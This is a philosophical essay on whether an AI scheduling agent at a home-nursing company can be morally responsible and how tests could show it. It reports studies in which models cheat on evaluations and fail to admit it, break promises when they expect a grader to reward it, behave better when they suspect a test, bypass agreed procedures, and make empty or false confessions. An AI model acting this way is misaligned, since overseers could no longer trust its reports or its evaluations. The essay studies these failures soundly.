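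It is unclear whether training a language model is more like bringing up a child or planting beliefs in someone. If developers rewarded the company's agent for saying "I am accountable for my decisions" whatever it had done, its view of itself would not rest on evidence. The third part, that this view does rest on evidence, would be easier to grant if the agent concluded from the log and the patient's record that it was to blame, then withdrew that conclusion when someone showed it that a human planner had moved the visit.

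A common objection to Fischer and Ravizza is that people could escape responsibility by refusing to take it. On their account, a swindler who sincerely came to believe that nobody is ever a fair target of blame would apparently not be responsible for his swindles, though most of us would blame him more for it. A refusal to own up may therefore show that an agent is responsible and behaving badly. The tester needs to find out whether the agent understands the charge it is rejecting.

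Ozer and Nti asked models to imagine having human impulses, including stress and a drive for self-preservation, and the models chose a dishonest or harmful shortcut in 64 of 700 dilemmas. Those answers contained an average of 3.2 of the excuses that criminologists have catalogued among human offenders, such as denying responsibility or promising to fix the problem later. The honest answers contained almost none. When the models answered as themselves, they chose a shortcut in only 1 of 700 dilemmas. Because the models were playing a part in the first test, their excuses show what they have learned about people, but not whether they understand their own faults.

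### Why an apology proves little

When a human planner apologises to the daughter, the apology is some evidence that he is sorry, because apologising embarrasses him, he may lose his job over it, and any insincerity would probably show. An AI agent can write any number of apologies without comparable consequences, and its developers can train it to write better ones, so its apology is weaker evidence.

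Developers can also train a model to admit its faults accurately. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering a user, the model receives a separate request for a confession, in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. Training rewarded honest confessions, and nothing the model confessed could lower the reward for its main answer.

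In one case, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a word count after each sentence, though some of the counts were wrong, and then confessed that it had not kept to the pattern. Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, it misbehaved without confessing 4.4% of the time. That appears to be a share of all its answers, so the share of its misbehaviour that went unconfessed must have been higher. According to OpenAI, nearly all missed confessions happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake.

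In another experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weak judge that the model could fool. As training went on, the model learned to cheat more in its main answers but confessed more accurately. Accurate confessions help people find a model's faults, but they are not enough to show that it takes responsibility for them. A person who stole more each week would not be taking responsibility for his thefts, even if he fully admitted each one when asked.

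Training a model to admit its mistakes can also make it more honest about other things. Li et al. (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 to admit its mistakes, then gave it secret objectives, such as getting a user to visit a particular website, and questioned it. They used the F1 score to measure how well the questioning detected these objectives. A score of 1 means it caught every hidden objective and raised no false alarms. The score was 0.98 for the trained model and 0 for the untrained one, which lied about its objectives.

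Training one model to admit its failures doesn't always make later models do the same. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier reduced false claims in one model by rewarding it for admitting when it couldn't do a task. OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports of 93.6% of the reviews they left incomplete.

### Accusing the agent falsely

A stronger test is to accuse the agent of things that were not its fault as well as things that were. Suppose the company collects 40 incidents that were the agent's fault and 40 that were somebody else's fault or nobody's. In one of the latter, a patient missed his visit because the nurse's car broke down. In another, a patient cancelled a visit herself and forgot to tell her son. For each incident, a tester writes a complaint blaming the agent, and all the complaints are equally detailed and angry. The agent can look at its records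 before it replies.

Agent C accepts the blame for nearly every incident, including 38 of the 40 that were its fault and 36 of the 40 that were not. Agent D accepts the blame for 34 of the 40 that were its fault and only 4 of the 40 that were not. Agent C would look better in a test that included only incidents where the agent was at fault.

Psychologists use a score called d-prime to measure how well people tell two kinds of case apart, allowing for some people saying yes more readily than others. A score of 0 means that the answers don't depend on the kind of case, and higher scores mean better discrimination. To calculate it, one takes the rate of saying yes when yes is correct and the rate when it is wrong, converts each into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, and subtracts the second from the first.

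- Agent C's 95% is 1.64 standard deviations above the middle and its 90% is 1.28 above, so its d-prime is 1.64 − 1.28, or about 0.36.
- Agent D's 85% is 1.04 above the middle and its 10% is 1.28 below, so its d-prime is 1.04 + 1.28, or about 2.3.

With only 40 cases of each kind, Agent C's true score could easily be 0, while Agent D's probably lies between 1.6 and 3.

Some models confess to things they have not done. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports how three models answered questions about traits that nobody had trained them to have, such as inventing citations or promoting themselves. For each of four traits, Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed on 7 or 8 of 40 questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most one. The low figures alone don't show that the Qwen models can tell the faults they have from those they don't, because a model that denied everything would also have low figures.

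False confessions can be detailed too. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), researchers trained models to imitate other models that had hidden quirks, then asked them about their goals. One control model, which had imitated a harmless model, described specific, sinister-sounding goals that it had not been given. Which goals it described depended largely on how the question was worded. So a tester should not treat detail as a sign of truth, and should ask about the same incident in several ways.

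A simple program could pass the test if it only had to look up who had changed each visit. The test should therefore also require the agent to tell being at fault from merely having caused something. Some of the 40 false accusations should concern harm that the agent did cause but had an excuse for. For example, it might have moved an insulin visit because the record wrongly said that the patient's wife gave him his injections. A good reply would say that it moved the visit, explain why it had thought this was safe, and offer to help. The true accusations should include faults that left no entry in the log, such as failing to act on a nurse's message that a patient seemed unwell.

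### Making amends and keeping promises

Suppose the agent restores the morning visit, asks the daughter what else would help, and searches the schedule for other patients whose medicine it might have delayed. It also passes her request for compensation to a manager, since it cannot approve payments. These actions are amends because they address the patient's loss and the risk of the same loss to others. A standard letter with a gift voucher would not be amends, particularly if the agent sent the same one to a man who thinks his nurse was rude.

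Amends usually involve promises, and the agent may promise things it cannot do. It might tell the daughter, "I'll phone you tomorrow to see how he is," when it has no telephone and won't run again until someone writes to it. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, call a promise like this an empty commitment. They sent 293 requests, such as one for a reminder to pay the rent, to four fairly small models that had no tools for acting later. In 45.9% of the replies, the model either made a promise it could not keep or claimed to have done something it had not done.

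A leading model, GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in only 4.4% of its replies. It avoided failure mostly by saying what it couldn't do. That figure is a little less reliable because the same model judged the replies. The small models' failure rate fell to 25% when the researchers told them that they could not act between messages. Many of their empty promises therefore arose because they lacked information about their own situation, which is a partial excuse.

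Models also break promises they could keep. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model, agreed to follow a set procedure ten times out of ten and bypassed it every time. None of the six models tested followed such instructions under ordinary conditions. When the researchers removed the tools that let models hand work to other agents, compliance rose from 0% to 75%. The models could therefore do what they had agreed to, but usually took an easier route when they had one.

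In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on six games, including one in which fishermen share a lake and everybody loses if they catch too much. Each model learned what it and the others had publicly announced, then chose privately what to do. On average, models departed from their announcements 56.6% of the time, and most of them did not mention in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. But the researchers had written the announcements themselves and told the models to maximise their own payoff. A person given the same instructions might reasonably conclude that nobody in the game expected to be believed.

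The company could run a fairer test with promises that the agent makes itself. Suppose the agent promises the daughter to phone before changing any of her father's visits, and the company gives it the means to do so. The tester then makes phoning inconvenient one day and compares how the agent treats her with how it treats a similar family to whom it has promised nothing. If it phones both families equally often, the promise made no difference, even if the agent kept it. If it can't reach the daughter in time, it should tell her afterwards that it broke its word and why, without waiting for her to find out.

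### Becoming answerable by saying so

The philosopher Maximilian Kiener argued in 2022 that people can take responsibility for harm done by AI systems in a way similar to making a promise, which creates an obligation just by being spoken. People who declare that they take responsibility become answerable for the harm, even if they were not responsible before. For Kiener, this means that they owe the injured person an explanation and perhaps also an apology and steps to prevent a repeat. He reasons that injured people have an interest in being owed an answer by somebody, and in being able to decide when that person has done enough.

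Kiener argues that only people involved in developing or using the system can make themselves answerable for what it does, because an offer from a stranger might insult the victim or distract from those who ought to answer. He also argues that nobody can make himself blameworthy by announcing it, since blame requires a fault. The manager who set the efficiency target could therefore write to the daughter and make himself answerable to her. If he then stopped replying to her questions, he would be failing in a duty to her.

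The agent probably couldn't do the same by writing, "I take responsibility for what happened to your father." If the company lets the agent write on its behalf, the letter may commit the company, as a letter from a clerk would. But the letter can put the agent itself under an obligation only if the agent is already capable of having obligations. A toddler who says "I promise" isn't bound by it, because he doesn't yet understand what he would owe. The agent's declaration presupposes the capacity the daughter wants evidence of, so it can't be that evidence. It could even do harm if the manager felt he no longer needed to write.

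### Acting differently after blame

A month later, the agent can save half an hour by moving the morning visit of a woman with Parkinson's disease, who needs her tablets on time. If it keeps the visit in place despite the worse result for the day, it has learned something from the insulin case. If it protects only insulin visits, it has learned too narrow a rule. If it refuses to move anybody's visit, including those of patients who would welcome a later start, it may just be avoiding complaints. If engineers have added a filter that blocks the change, the company has learned from the case, though the agent may not have.

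Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, argues that we can hold machines responsible in some of the ways we hold one another responsible. We can criticise a system, make demands of it, and use penalties or correction to improve what it does. He compares this with fining a company, which we do although a company can't feel guilty, and he admits that it falls short of the full responsibility we ascribe to people. This is a sensible way to treat machines, but it requires very little of them. A spam filter also improves when users correct it, so improving after correction is not enough to show that an agent has taken responsibility.

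The philosopher Victoria McGeer gives blame a larger role, arguing that holding people responsible helps to form and maintain their capacity for responsibility. When a mother tells her son that he should have thought of his sister, she is treating him as a little more considerate than he is. He wants to live up to this, so the next time he thinks about what his mother would say, and gradually he becomes able to act for his sister's sake. Adults also stay sensitive to moral reasons partly because others expect it of them.

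If McGeer is right, a single early test could be misleading. An agent that answers badly for its first fault might answer well for its tenth because people have treated it as answerable in between. This requires something in the agent that blame can develop, such as a child's concern for what his mother thinks of him. We don't know whether an AI agent has anything like this, but we can look at how its conduct changes.

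The tester could start with three identical copies of the company's agent. The first receives a rule never to move a visit when the patient's record has an insulin warning. The second receives the daughter's letter, which describes what happened to her father but contains no rule. The third receives an equally angry letter from a man whose complaint is unfounded, because his mother had asked for her visit to be moved. All three then plan rounds that include the woman with Parkinson's disease and several patients whose visits could safely be moved later.

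The tester would have good evidence that the agent understood the point of the daughter's blame if the second copy protected the woman's visit, the first did so less reliably, and the third went on as before, while all three still moved the harmless visits. If the two copies that received angry letters instead became equally cautious about everything, they were reacting to the anger. The tester would need many such cases, because one plan could easily turn out well or badly by chance.

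An agent may also change its behaviour only to avoid blame. In *Blame, What is it Good For?*, Briggs proposes that social robots should predict how others will blame them and how that blame will affect later interactions. His example is a robot that guards sheep and raises so many false alarms that the villagers stop coming when it warns them of a wolf. He calls such impression management a good fallback where there are no agreed rules, but notes that a robot concerned only with what its group thinks would have no reason to avoid a wrong that the group accepts.

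In Ozer and Nti's experiment, Kimi K3 cheated in 57 of 60 runs when nobody mentioned checking, but in only 26 of 60 when a note said that a human auditor would review every change to the files. People also behave better when someone is watching, so this alone doesn't show that Kimi K3 cares only about being caught. To find out whether the company's agent has learned more from the daughter's letter than to avoid being caught, the tester should include some plans that, as far as the agent can tell, nobody will check.

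## How much evidence is enough, over time and against imitation

An unchecked plan is a better test than a checked one, but a single plan proves little. If the company's agent keeps the Parkinson's patient's morning visit when nobody seems to be checking, the reason may be that she needs her tablets on time, or that traffic made a change pointless that day. An agent that protected patients at random half the time would pass any single test half the time.

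### What a long record adds

A long record makes luck an unlikely explanation, and it includes situations the tester may not have thought of. In two years of home visits, a flood may close half the town's roads, or a son may ask for the code to his mother's key safe while she is in hospital. Nobody tells the agent that these cases raise a moral question. An essay on measuring models' attitudes to animals, *stated values revealed habits*, argues that the scenarios in many tests of models' values are too simple to predict what the models do in real use.

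Ordinary work also brings temptation, but a tester has to create it on purpose. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026), Anthropic did this by leaving something useful for a task just outside the area where the agent was supposed to stay.

Sometimes doing the right thing conflicts with the agent's own goal. *GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6* describes a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran a vending-machine business for a year, trying to make as much money as it could. It promised a customer a refund, then debated whether to pay the $3.50, reasoning that "every dollar counts". Making the promise had cost it nothing, so only its decision about the payment could show whether it took the promise seriously.

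Testing an agent over time also lets the tester compare what it says with what it later does. *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a study in which AISI put five leading models through 475 test runs each, and all five cheated in some. When AISI asked the models about it, they named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. Some had considered whether an act was cheating and done it anyway. Interviewing the models about the ethics of cheating would not have revealed any of this.

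Arike, Donoway and colleagues warn in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* that an agent's goals may shift over long periods without supervision while its behaviour changes only subtly. A tester who approved the agent in January might not notice it giving patients' safety a little less weight each month through November.

Even so, an agent could have a long, excellent record without being responsible. It might be copying what people write, trying to please whoever scores it, or behaving well because it suspects a test. Each explanation predicts different conduct, so a tester can check for it.

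### Imitation learned from human text

In 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine leaked a conversation in which the company's language model LaMDA said that being turned off "would be exactly like death for me". In an essay on York University's news site (YFile, 2023), the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch used the case to explain what they call the *gaming problem* in testing for sentience, the capacity to feel. A system games a test of sentience when it draws on human-written text to produce behaviour that usually persuades people, without having the feelings that the behaviour normally indicates. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. LaMDA's training text was full of descriptions of fear that readers find believable, so its producing another one was no evidence of fear.

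The problem also affects behaviour other than speech. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient for training doctors. Its face shows pain when a doctor presses too hard. A wince is good evidence of pain in a person, but the robot only converts pressure into an expression. An octopus that nurses a wound has not learned from human text what would convince us. Andrews and Birch therefore accept such behaviour as evidence in animals, but want tests of AI to look for internal features that the system cannot fake.

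Gaming is less of a problem for tests of reasons-responsiveness. An agent that protects patients in hundreds of unfamiliar cases can respond to reasons, however it learned to, just as someone who learned to swim by copying other swimmers can swim. But the agent may have copied only the examples, and would then fail in situations unlike them.

If an agent is only imitating what people have written, it should do best on cases they have written about a great deal and worse on cases they rarely describe. It may also say things that would be true of a person but not of itself, such as that it lay awake all night. The best tests would therefore use problems that people never face. For example, the tester could ask what the agent should do on finding that another copy of itself has promised a family something impossible. The tester should also keep inventing new tests, because descriptions of old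 ones enter the training text of later models. Andrews and Birch expected their own essay to end up there too.

### Learning to please whoever grades

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers want or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two kinds of model behave identically, so watching them for longer will not tell them apart.

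Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tell them apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* by changing what a model believes about its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from several stages of one training run, which included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained the copies further on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other's implied the reverse. Putting these claims in the instructions would have been simpler, but the model might have disbelieved them or recognised a test.

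Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and found that they could not finish the task without it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that a version from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the effect of this belief grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Without any of the invented documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as in the 87% condition, which suggests that it mostly kept its word only when it believed that honesty would score well.

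The researchers checked the method on models whose leanings they already knew. They trained three copies of another model to flatter the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks the method identified the right target each time. The o3 versions they tested had no safety training, so the results do not show how the released model behaves, but they do show that a model can keep promises for reasons unrelated to promising.

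The nursing company could adapt the design. One copy of its agent would learn that the company's auditors reward candour and that families prefer reassurance, and another would learn the opposite. Both copies would then have to report the same mistake. If both reported it frankly, neither the auditors' wishes nor the families' would explain their honesty. The test is still behavioural, because the company changes what the agent believes but judges it only by its conduct.

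A failure would not exempt the agent from blame. A courtier who lies whenever it pleases the king is still to blame for lying. If we find that the agent was pleasing its grader, we lose our reason to credit it with concern for patients, but we do not learn that it is incapable of such concern.

### Behaving well when it suspects a test

Models increasingly consider whether somebody is testing them. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the institute's pre-release tests of models. In 96% of its runs in one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

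An agent can suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently, just as a shop assistant who suspects that a mystery shopper is in the queue may serve everybody as usual. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this "evaluation invariance". In Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2, a judge model found that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little indication of how much the choices changed, or whether they changed for the better.

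*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured the change directly in a small experiment that gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% without it and 53% with it). peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also took almost no shortcuts in most of the other tempting environments, but it sometimes misreported the numbers in its own code, so a tester who counted only shortcuts would have overestimated its honesty.

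A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens its good conduct as evidence much more than its bad conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues, who studied the AISI incident, recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, particularly when the model's grounds for suspecting a simulation are as poor as Mythos 5's were. Good conduct is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they recognised a test. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had the same difficulty with early versions of Opus 4.6. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, those versions suspected tests so often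 that Apollo did not expect to learn much about their values without substantial further experiments.

More realistic tests help. Anthropic now bases some on records of real work inside the company, though Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic doesn't consider this sufficient. The nursing company has an advantage because its agent does real work every day. A human planner could check every round before the nurses set out, without telling the agent, and compare its real plans with its plans in obvious tests. If the agent protects patients in 99% of tests but 90% of real rounds, only the 90% describes how it treats patients.

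### What 300 faultless cases are worth

Suppose the agent had 300 chances to save time by putting a patient at risk and never took one. If its true fault rate were 1%, the chance of a faultless record would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. A higher rate would make such a record even less likely. We could therefore say with 95% confidence that the agent's fault rate is below about 1%.

This is weaker than it sounds, because an agent with a fault rate of 1% would endanger a patient about every five days if such occasions arose 20 times a day. The company would need about 3,000 faultless cases to lower the limit to 0.1%.

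The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, meaning that the result of one does not make the result of another more likely. If the 300 occasions involved only 30 patients, and the agent always treated the same patient in the same way, the company would have seen only 30 independent cases, and the limit would be nearly 10%. Even 3,000 independent cases would show only that the agent is reliable on occasions like those in the sample. That is not enough to show moral responsibility, since a lift can have a better record and nobody thinks a lift is morally responsible.

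### Adding up separate tests

To judge whether the agent is responsible and not merely reliable, the tester has to compare explanations, which she can do with Bayes' rule. She asks how likely the evidence would be if the agent were responsible, and if it were an imitator, meaning an agent that shows the outward signs of responsibility without the capacities behind them. Evidence that is twice as likely in the first case doubles the odds that the agent is responsible, while evidence that is equally likely in both doesn't change the odds.

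Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of 10,000 agents are responsible and the other 9,900 are imitators. A responsible agent passes a certain kind of test 90% of the time and an imitator passes it 45% of the time, so a pass favours responsibility two to one. After ten independent tests, about 35 responsible agents and three or four imitators have passed them all. An agent with ten passes therefore has about a 91% chance of being responsible, up from 1% before any test. Calculating with odds gives the same answer, since each pass doubles the odds and ten passes turn 1 to 99 into 1,024 to 99.

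If imitators pass almost as often as responsible agents, so that a pass favours responsibility by only 1.05 to one, about 2,150 agents pass all ten tests, including the 35 responsible ones. The probability that a passing agent is responsible is then about 1.6%, hardly more than at the start. Well-worded apologies are probably tests this weak. Testing agents with both false and true accusations should separate the two groups better, but nobody knows by how much, because nobody has a set of AI agents known to be responsible on which to measure the pass rates.

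In the stronger kind of test, a failure counts for more than a pass. Responsible agents fail it 10% of the time and imitators 55% of the time, so an imitator is 5.5 times as likely to fail. An agent with nine passes and one failure would have about a 48% probability of being responsible, compared with 91% after ten passes. The starting probability matters too. Someone who began at one in 10,000 would reach only about 9% after ten passes, and no result would change the mind of someone who began certain that no machine could be responsible.

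The weakest point is the assumption that the ten tests are independent. The tester may multiply the odds each time only if an imitator that passed one test is no more likely than other imitators to pass the next. Suppose one imitator in twenty can recognise this kind of test and always behaves perfectly in it. About 495 imitators will then pass all ten tests, and the probability that an agent with a perfect record is responsible falls from 91% to about 7%. By this point, more perfect results of the same kind would lower the probability further, to about 2% after another ten tests, because responsible agents sometimes slip and these imitators never do.

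She should therefore vary the kind of test, so that an imitator would need several unrelated tricks to pass them all. Problems that people never face can expose copying. Giving copies of the agent opposite beliefs about the grader can expose one that wants to please, and unannounced checks on real rounds can expose one that is acting for the test.

### Whose record it is

These calculations assume that one agent took all the tests. But the company may run seventeen copies of its agent at once, which raises the question of whether they are one agent or seventeen. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, addresses this question and proposes counting each coherent bundle of beliefs and desires as one agent.

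"The agent" might mean the trained model (the set of numbers that training produced), one running copy of it, or the deployed product, which combines a model with its instructions, tools and stored memory. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) considers a related question about minds. No single piece of hardware matches a conversation neatly, so the paper prefers what it calls the virtual instance view, on which the individual is the model as it runs in one conversation. But a service may switch models halfway through a conversation, and on this view the user would then have talked to two minds. On the rival thread view, the individual follows the conversation through the change, so the user would have talked to one.

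Whether the responsible agent is the model, the running copy or the whole product may depend on which sense of responsibility we mean. If the agent gives too little weight to patients who live alone, that disposition probably belongs to the trained model and its instructions, so every copy shares it. In the attributability sense, the responsible agent would therefore be the model as the company has set it up. Answerability requires access to the reasons behind a particular decision. The running copy has that access, and so does the product if it stores the reasons. Accountability involves keeping promises and making amends over weeks, which only a product with a lasting memory could do.

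An agent's old record can be a poor guide to its behaviour after retraining. In peralice's experiment, one line of text changed the conduct of the later of two successive versions but not the earlier one, and the two versions in Højmark and colleagues' experiment came from the same training run. *How to Count AIs* describes a hypothetical agent that might remain the same agent while its model, instructions and conversations all change piece by piece. Even so, the company could not assume it would behave the same way. The old record would help set a starting probability for the new version, but the tests would have to begin again.

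Copying an agent lets us collect evidence faster, because seventeen copies meet seventeen times as many cases. But copies of one model are likely to share its blind spots, so the cases are less independent than they look. Copying also complicates promises. If the company copies only the model, the new copy does not know that the agent promised to phone the daughter. If it copies the whole conversation too, two agents remember making the promise, and it is unclear which of them owes her the call, though a sensible agent would make sure that one of them phoned.

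Memory loss affects answerability most. A copy that has forgotten the insulin case can read the log and write, "I moved the visit," but it is like a man with amnesia reading his own diary. It can still discuss the reasons for the decision with the daughter if the log includes them. Without them, it can only guess, and a language model's guess will probably sound like a memory. The company should therefore store the model version, instructions and stated reasons with each decision. Otherwise it could clear the agent's memory after a complaint and present the daughter with an agent that had a spotless record.

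### Responsibility by degrees

Parents give a child responsibility in steps, before they have proof that she can handle it. They let her look after a hamster, then walk to school alone, then mind her brother for an hour. At each step the possible harm is small enough to risk, and an adult still answers for what goes wrong. The law has also recognised degrees of responsibility. In England and Wales, a child under ten cannot be guilty of a crime. Until 1998, courts also presumed that a child aged ten to thirteen did not know his act was seriously wrong, so the prosecution had to prove that he knew this as well as that he had done it. The same presumption is sensible for an artificial agent, since its conduct may look just like a responsible person's but have a different cause.

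The company could first let its agent move visits that hardly matter, then visits where timing matters but a human planner checks the change, and only much later visits where a mistake could kill. Each step would produce evidence for deciding whether to take the next. But the decision to give the agent a task depends on its reliability and does not settle whether anyone could fairly blame it. Until that is settled, the manager should remain answerable to families for every change.

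The comparison with children fails in two ways. The boy in McGeer's example moves from pleasing his mother to acting for his sister's sake, but in the o3 training run the model became more ready to side with its grader as training went on. A child also remains the same person while she learns, so her parents can still rely on most of what they have seen her do. If the company replaced the model behind its agent overnight, the agent should go back to moving only the visits that hardly matter.

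## The objection that something inside the agent is missing

Suppose the nursing company's agent has passed every test after two years. Many philosophers would still deny that it is responsible for anything, because they think an agent can behave well while lacking something essential. Some would say it feels nothing, others that its words mean nothing to it, that it isn't aware of itself as the one acting, or that its values are really somebody else's.

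### Whether a responsible agent must be able to feel

When you touch a hot stove, the information that it is hot reaches your memory, your speech and the muscles of your arm. It also hurts. Philosophers call the availability of the information access consciousness. The hurting is an example of phenomenal consciousness, which means that there is something it is like to be you. A responsible agent clearly needs access consciousness, and a computer can have it, so the dispute is about phenomenal consciousness.

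The philosopher Kenneth Himma holds that a moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely and must know right from wrong. Knowing right from wrong involves having moral concepts, grasping basic principles, seeing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in clear cases. An agent's conduct could show much of this knowledge. But Himma thinks these capacities presuppose consciousness, and that it makes sense to praise or punish only a being that can feel things like pride and shame.

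Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, gives a fuller argument. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one, but has no experiences. It complains about the cold and cries at sad films, yet feels nothing. Véliz argues that zombies could not be moral agents, and that computer programs resemble them:

1. A morally responsible agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
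2. To act for the reason that something would hurt somebody, an agent must understand what it means to be hurt.
3. Nobody can understand this without having felt pleasure and pain.
4. Zombies and computer programs have felt neither.
5. So they are not morally responsible, whatever they do.

If you ask a zombie to get off your foot because it hurts, it may step back, but Véliz doubts that your pain would be its reason. She thinks that something that feels nothing can only have values as a list of weighted items. She does not require an agent to have felt every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour.

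Véliz adds that nobody can write morality down as instructions. A programmer might tell a robot not to make people cry, as a substitute for not making them suffer, but the robot would refuse to vaccinate children. He could add an exception for vaccinations, but the robot would fail in the next case he had not foreseen. This is a good objection to programs made of written rules, but it has less force against a large language model, because nobody writes its rules. Véliz also says that we can only programme an algorithm, never persuade it with good reasons. That was a fair description of the programs she had in mind, but the daughter can write the company's agent a letter that changes how it plans. A tester can then investigate whether the agent responded to her reasons or only to her anger.

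### Semler's case against the requirement

Semler asks us to imagine helping engineers build a robot that is a moral agent, where the one thing they cannot give it is phenomenal consciousness. She goes through the four capacities she thinks a moral agent needs, looking for one the engineers could not build.

The robot must be able to act intentionally, which requires beliefs, desires and intentions. A woman who believes that Switzerland is a country relies on this belief when she packs her passport, but the belief doesn't feel like anything. Desires are harder, because wanting something often does feel like something. Still, a teacher can want a marker to write on the whiteboard without feeling anything about the marker. Some philosophers define desire by the pleasure of satisfying it, but if satisfying a desire causes the pleasure, the pleasure is separate from the desire.

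The robot must have moral concepts. The hardest one for an unfeeling robot is pain. We can think about pain both as something we feel and as something that happens to other people, but the robot could think about it only in the second way. It would know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. Semler thinks this is enough for the robot to know its obligations and how to fulfil them.

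The agent must also respond to moral reasons. Véliz holds that an agent can change course for a reason only if it feels moved by that reason. Semler replies that people often decide what is right without much feeling, or while their feelings favour something else. Suppose a woman decided a series of difficult moral cases, adapting sensibly to the facts each time, and we then learned that no feeling had influenced her decisions. We would not conclude that she had been unresponsive to reasons.

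Finally, the robot must understand morality, and many people think this requires empathy. Semler distinguishes affective empathy, which is sharing another person's feelings, from cognitive empathy, which is working out what they are. The robot would have only cognitive empathy. She argues that even in people, moral understanding depends less on shared feeling than it seems to. Someone who has sometimes been sad should not claim to understand depression on that basis. A person who has never been a refugee can still understand why being one matters morally. None of us can imagine what it is like for an octopus to suffer, yet we can understand why it is wrong to make one suffer.

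Semler then supposes that the zombie has harmed someone. It knows that it did wrong, and it can give its reasons for acting, explain why they did not justify the act, and offer to compensate the victim. It lacks only the knowledge of how it feels to be harmed, and she sees no reason why this should stop us from holding it responsible.

Véliz could answer that everyone in Semler's examples has felt something, and that a small amount of felt pain and pleasure may be what lets people extend their understanding to depression, refugees and octopuses. Semler admits that she knows of no being that understands morality without any consciousness, so her claim is partly speculative. But she thinks defenders of the requirement must explain why a little experience makes the difference when a great deal of knowledge about pain does not.

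This demand seems too strict. A few people are born unable to feel physical pain. If one of them broke somebody's arm in a fight, we would blame him and reject the excuse that he could not understand what he had done. Véliz could reply that the man has felt grief or fear. But then he understands physical pain through a very different kind of suffering, together with what he has learned about how the two compare. It is not clear why that learning could not be enough by itself.

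Another worry is that an agent without feelings would never care enough to act well. Semler replies that it could still want other people to be well off. It might even have fewer selfish desires than we do, since satisfying them would bring it no pleasure.

Semler's case is weaker for accountability than for the other senses of responsibility. She concedes that some of our practices, such as praise meant to make the agent happy, would be out of place with an unfeeling agent. She also concedes that her argument will not convince anyone whose theory of responsibility centres on emotions, as Strawson's does. Himma's remark about pride and shame has some force on accountability even if Semler is right about everything else.

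Véliz also warns that if we wrongly treated an algorithm as a moral agent, the people behind it could escape blame. She considers this more important than her doubt that machines will ever fully match us. This risk gives the company a reason to be cautious, but it does not show that the company's agent isn't responsible.

If responsibility requires feeling, an agent's conduct is evidence of responsibility only to the extent that it is evidence of feeling. Conduct could never prove that the agent feels, because a philosophical zombie, which feels nothing, would behave the same way. But other people's conduct doesn't prove that they feel either.

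### Whether social competence is evidence of feeling

Novelli argued in the 2018 paper *Psychopathic Killer Robots!* that a machine's conduct could be evidence that it has feelings. People with psychopathy report weaker feelings than other people, including less fear of pain, and Novelli says that they also fail at certain social tasks, such as using moral language properly. He quotes a prisoner who told the psychologist Robert Hare that he felt remorse for a murder and then, when Hare pressed him, said that he didn't "feel bad inside about it". Novelli infers that people need feelings to use moral words competently. A machine that used moral words competently and reliably would therefore give us some evidence that it had feelings too.

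He concluded that we should then treat the machine as having moral standing, that is, as something we owe concern. But if Véliz is right that responsibility requires feeling, the same evidence would also remove an obstacle to holding the machine responsible. In 2018 the question was remote. Novelli's example of a machine was a 2015 Google chatbot that answered "what is immoral?" with "the fact that you have a child".

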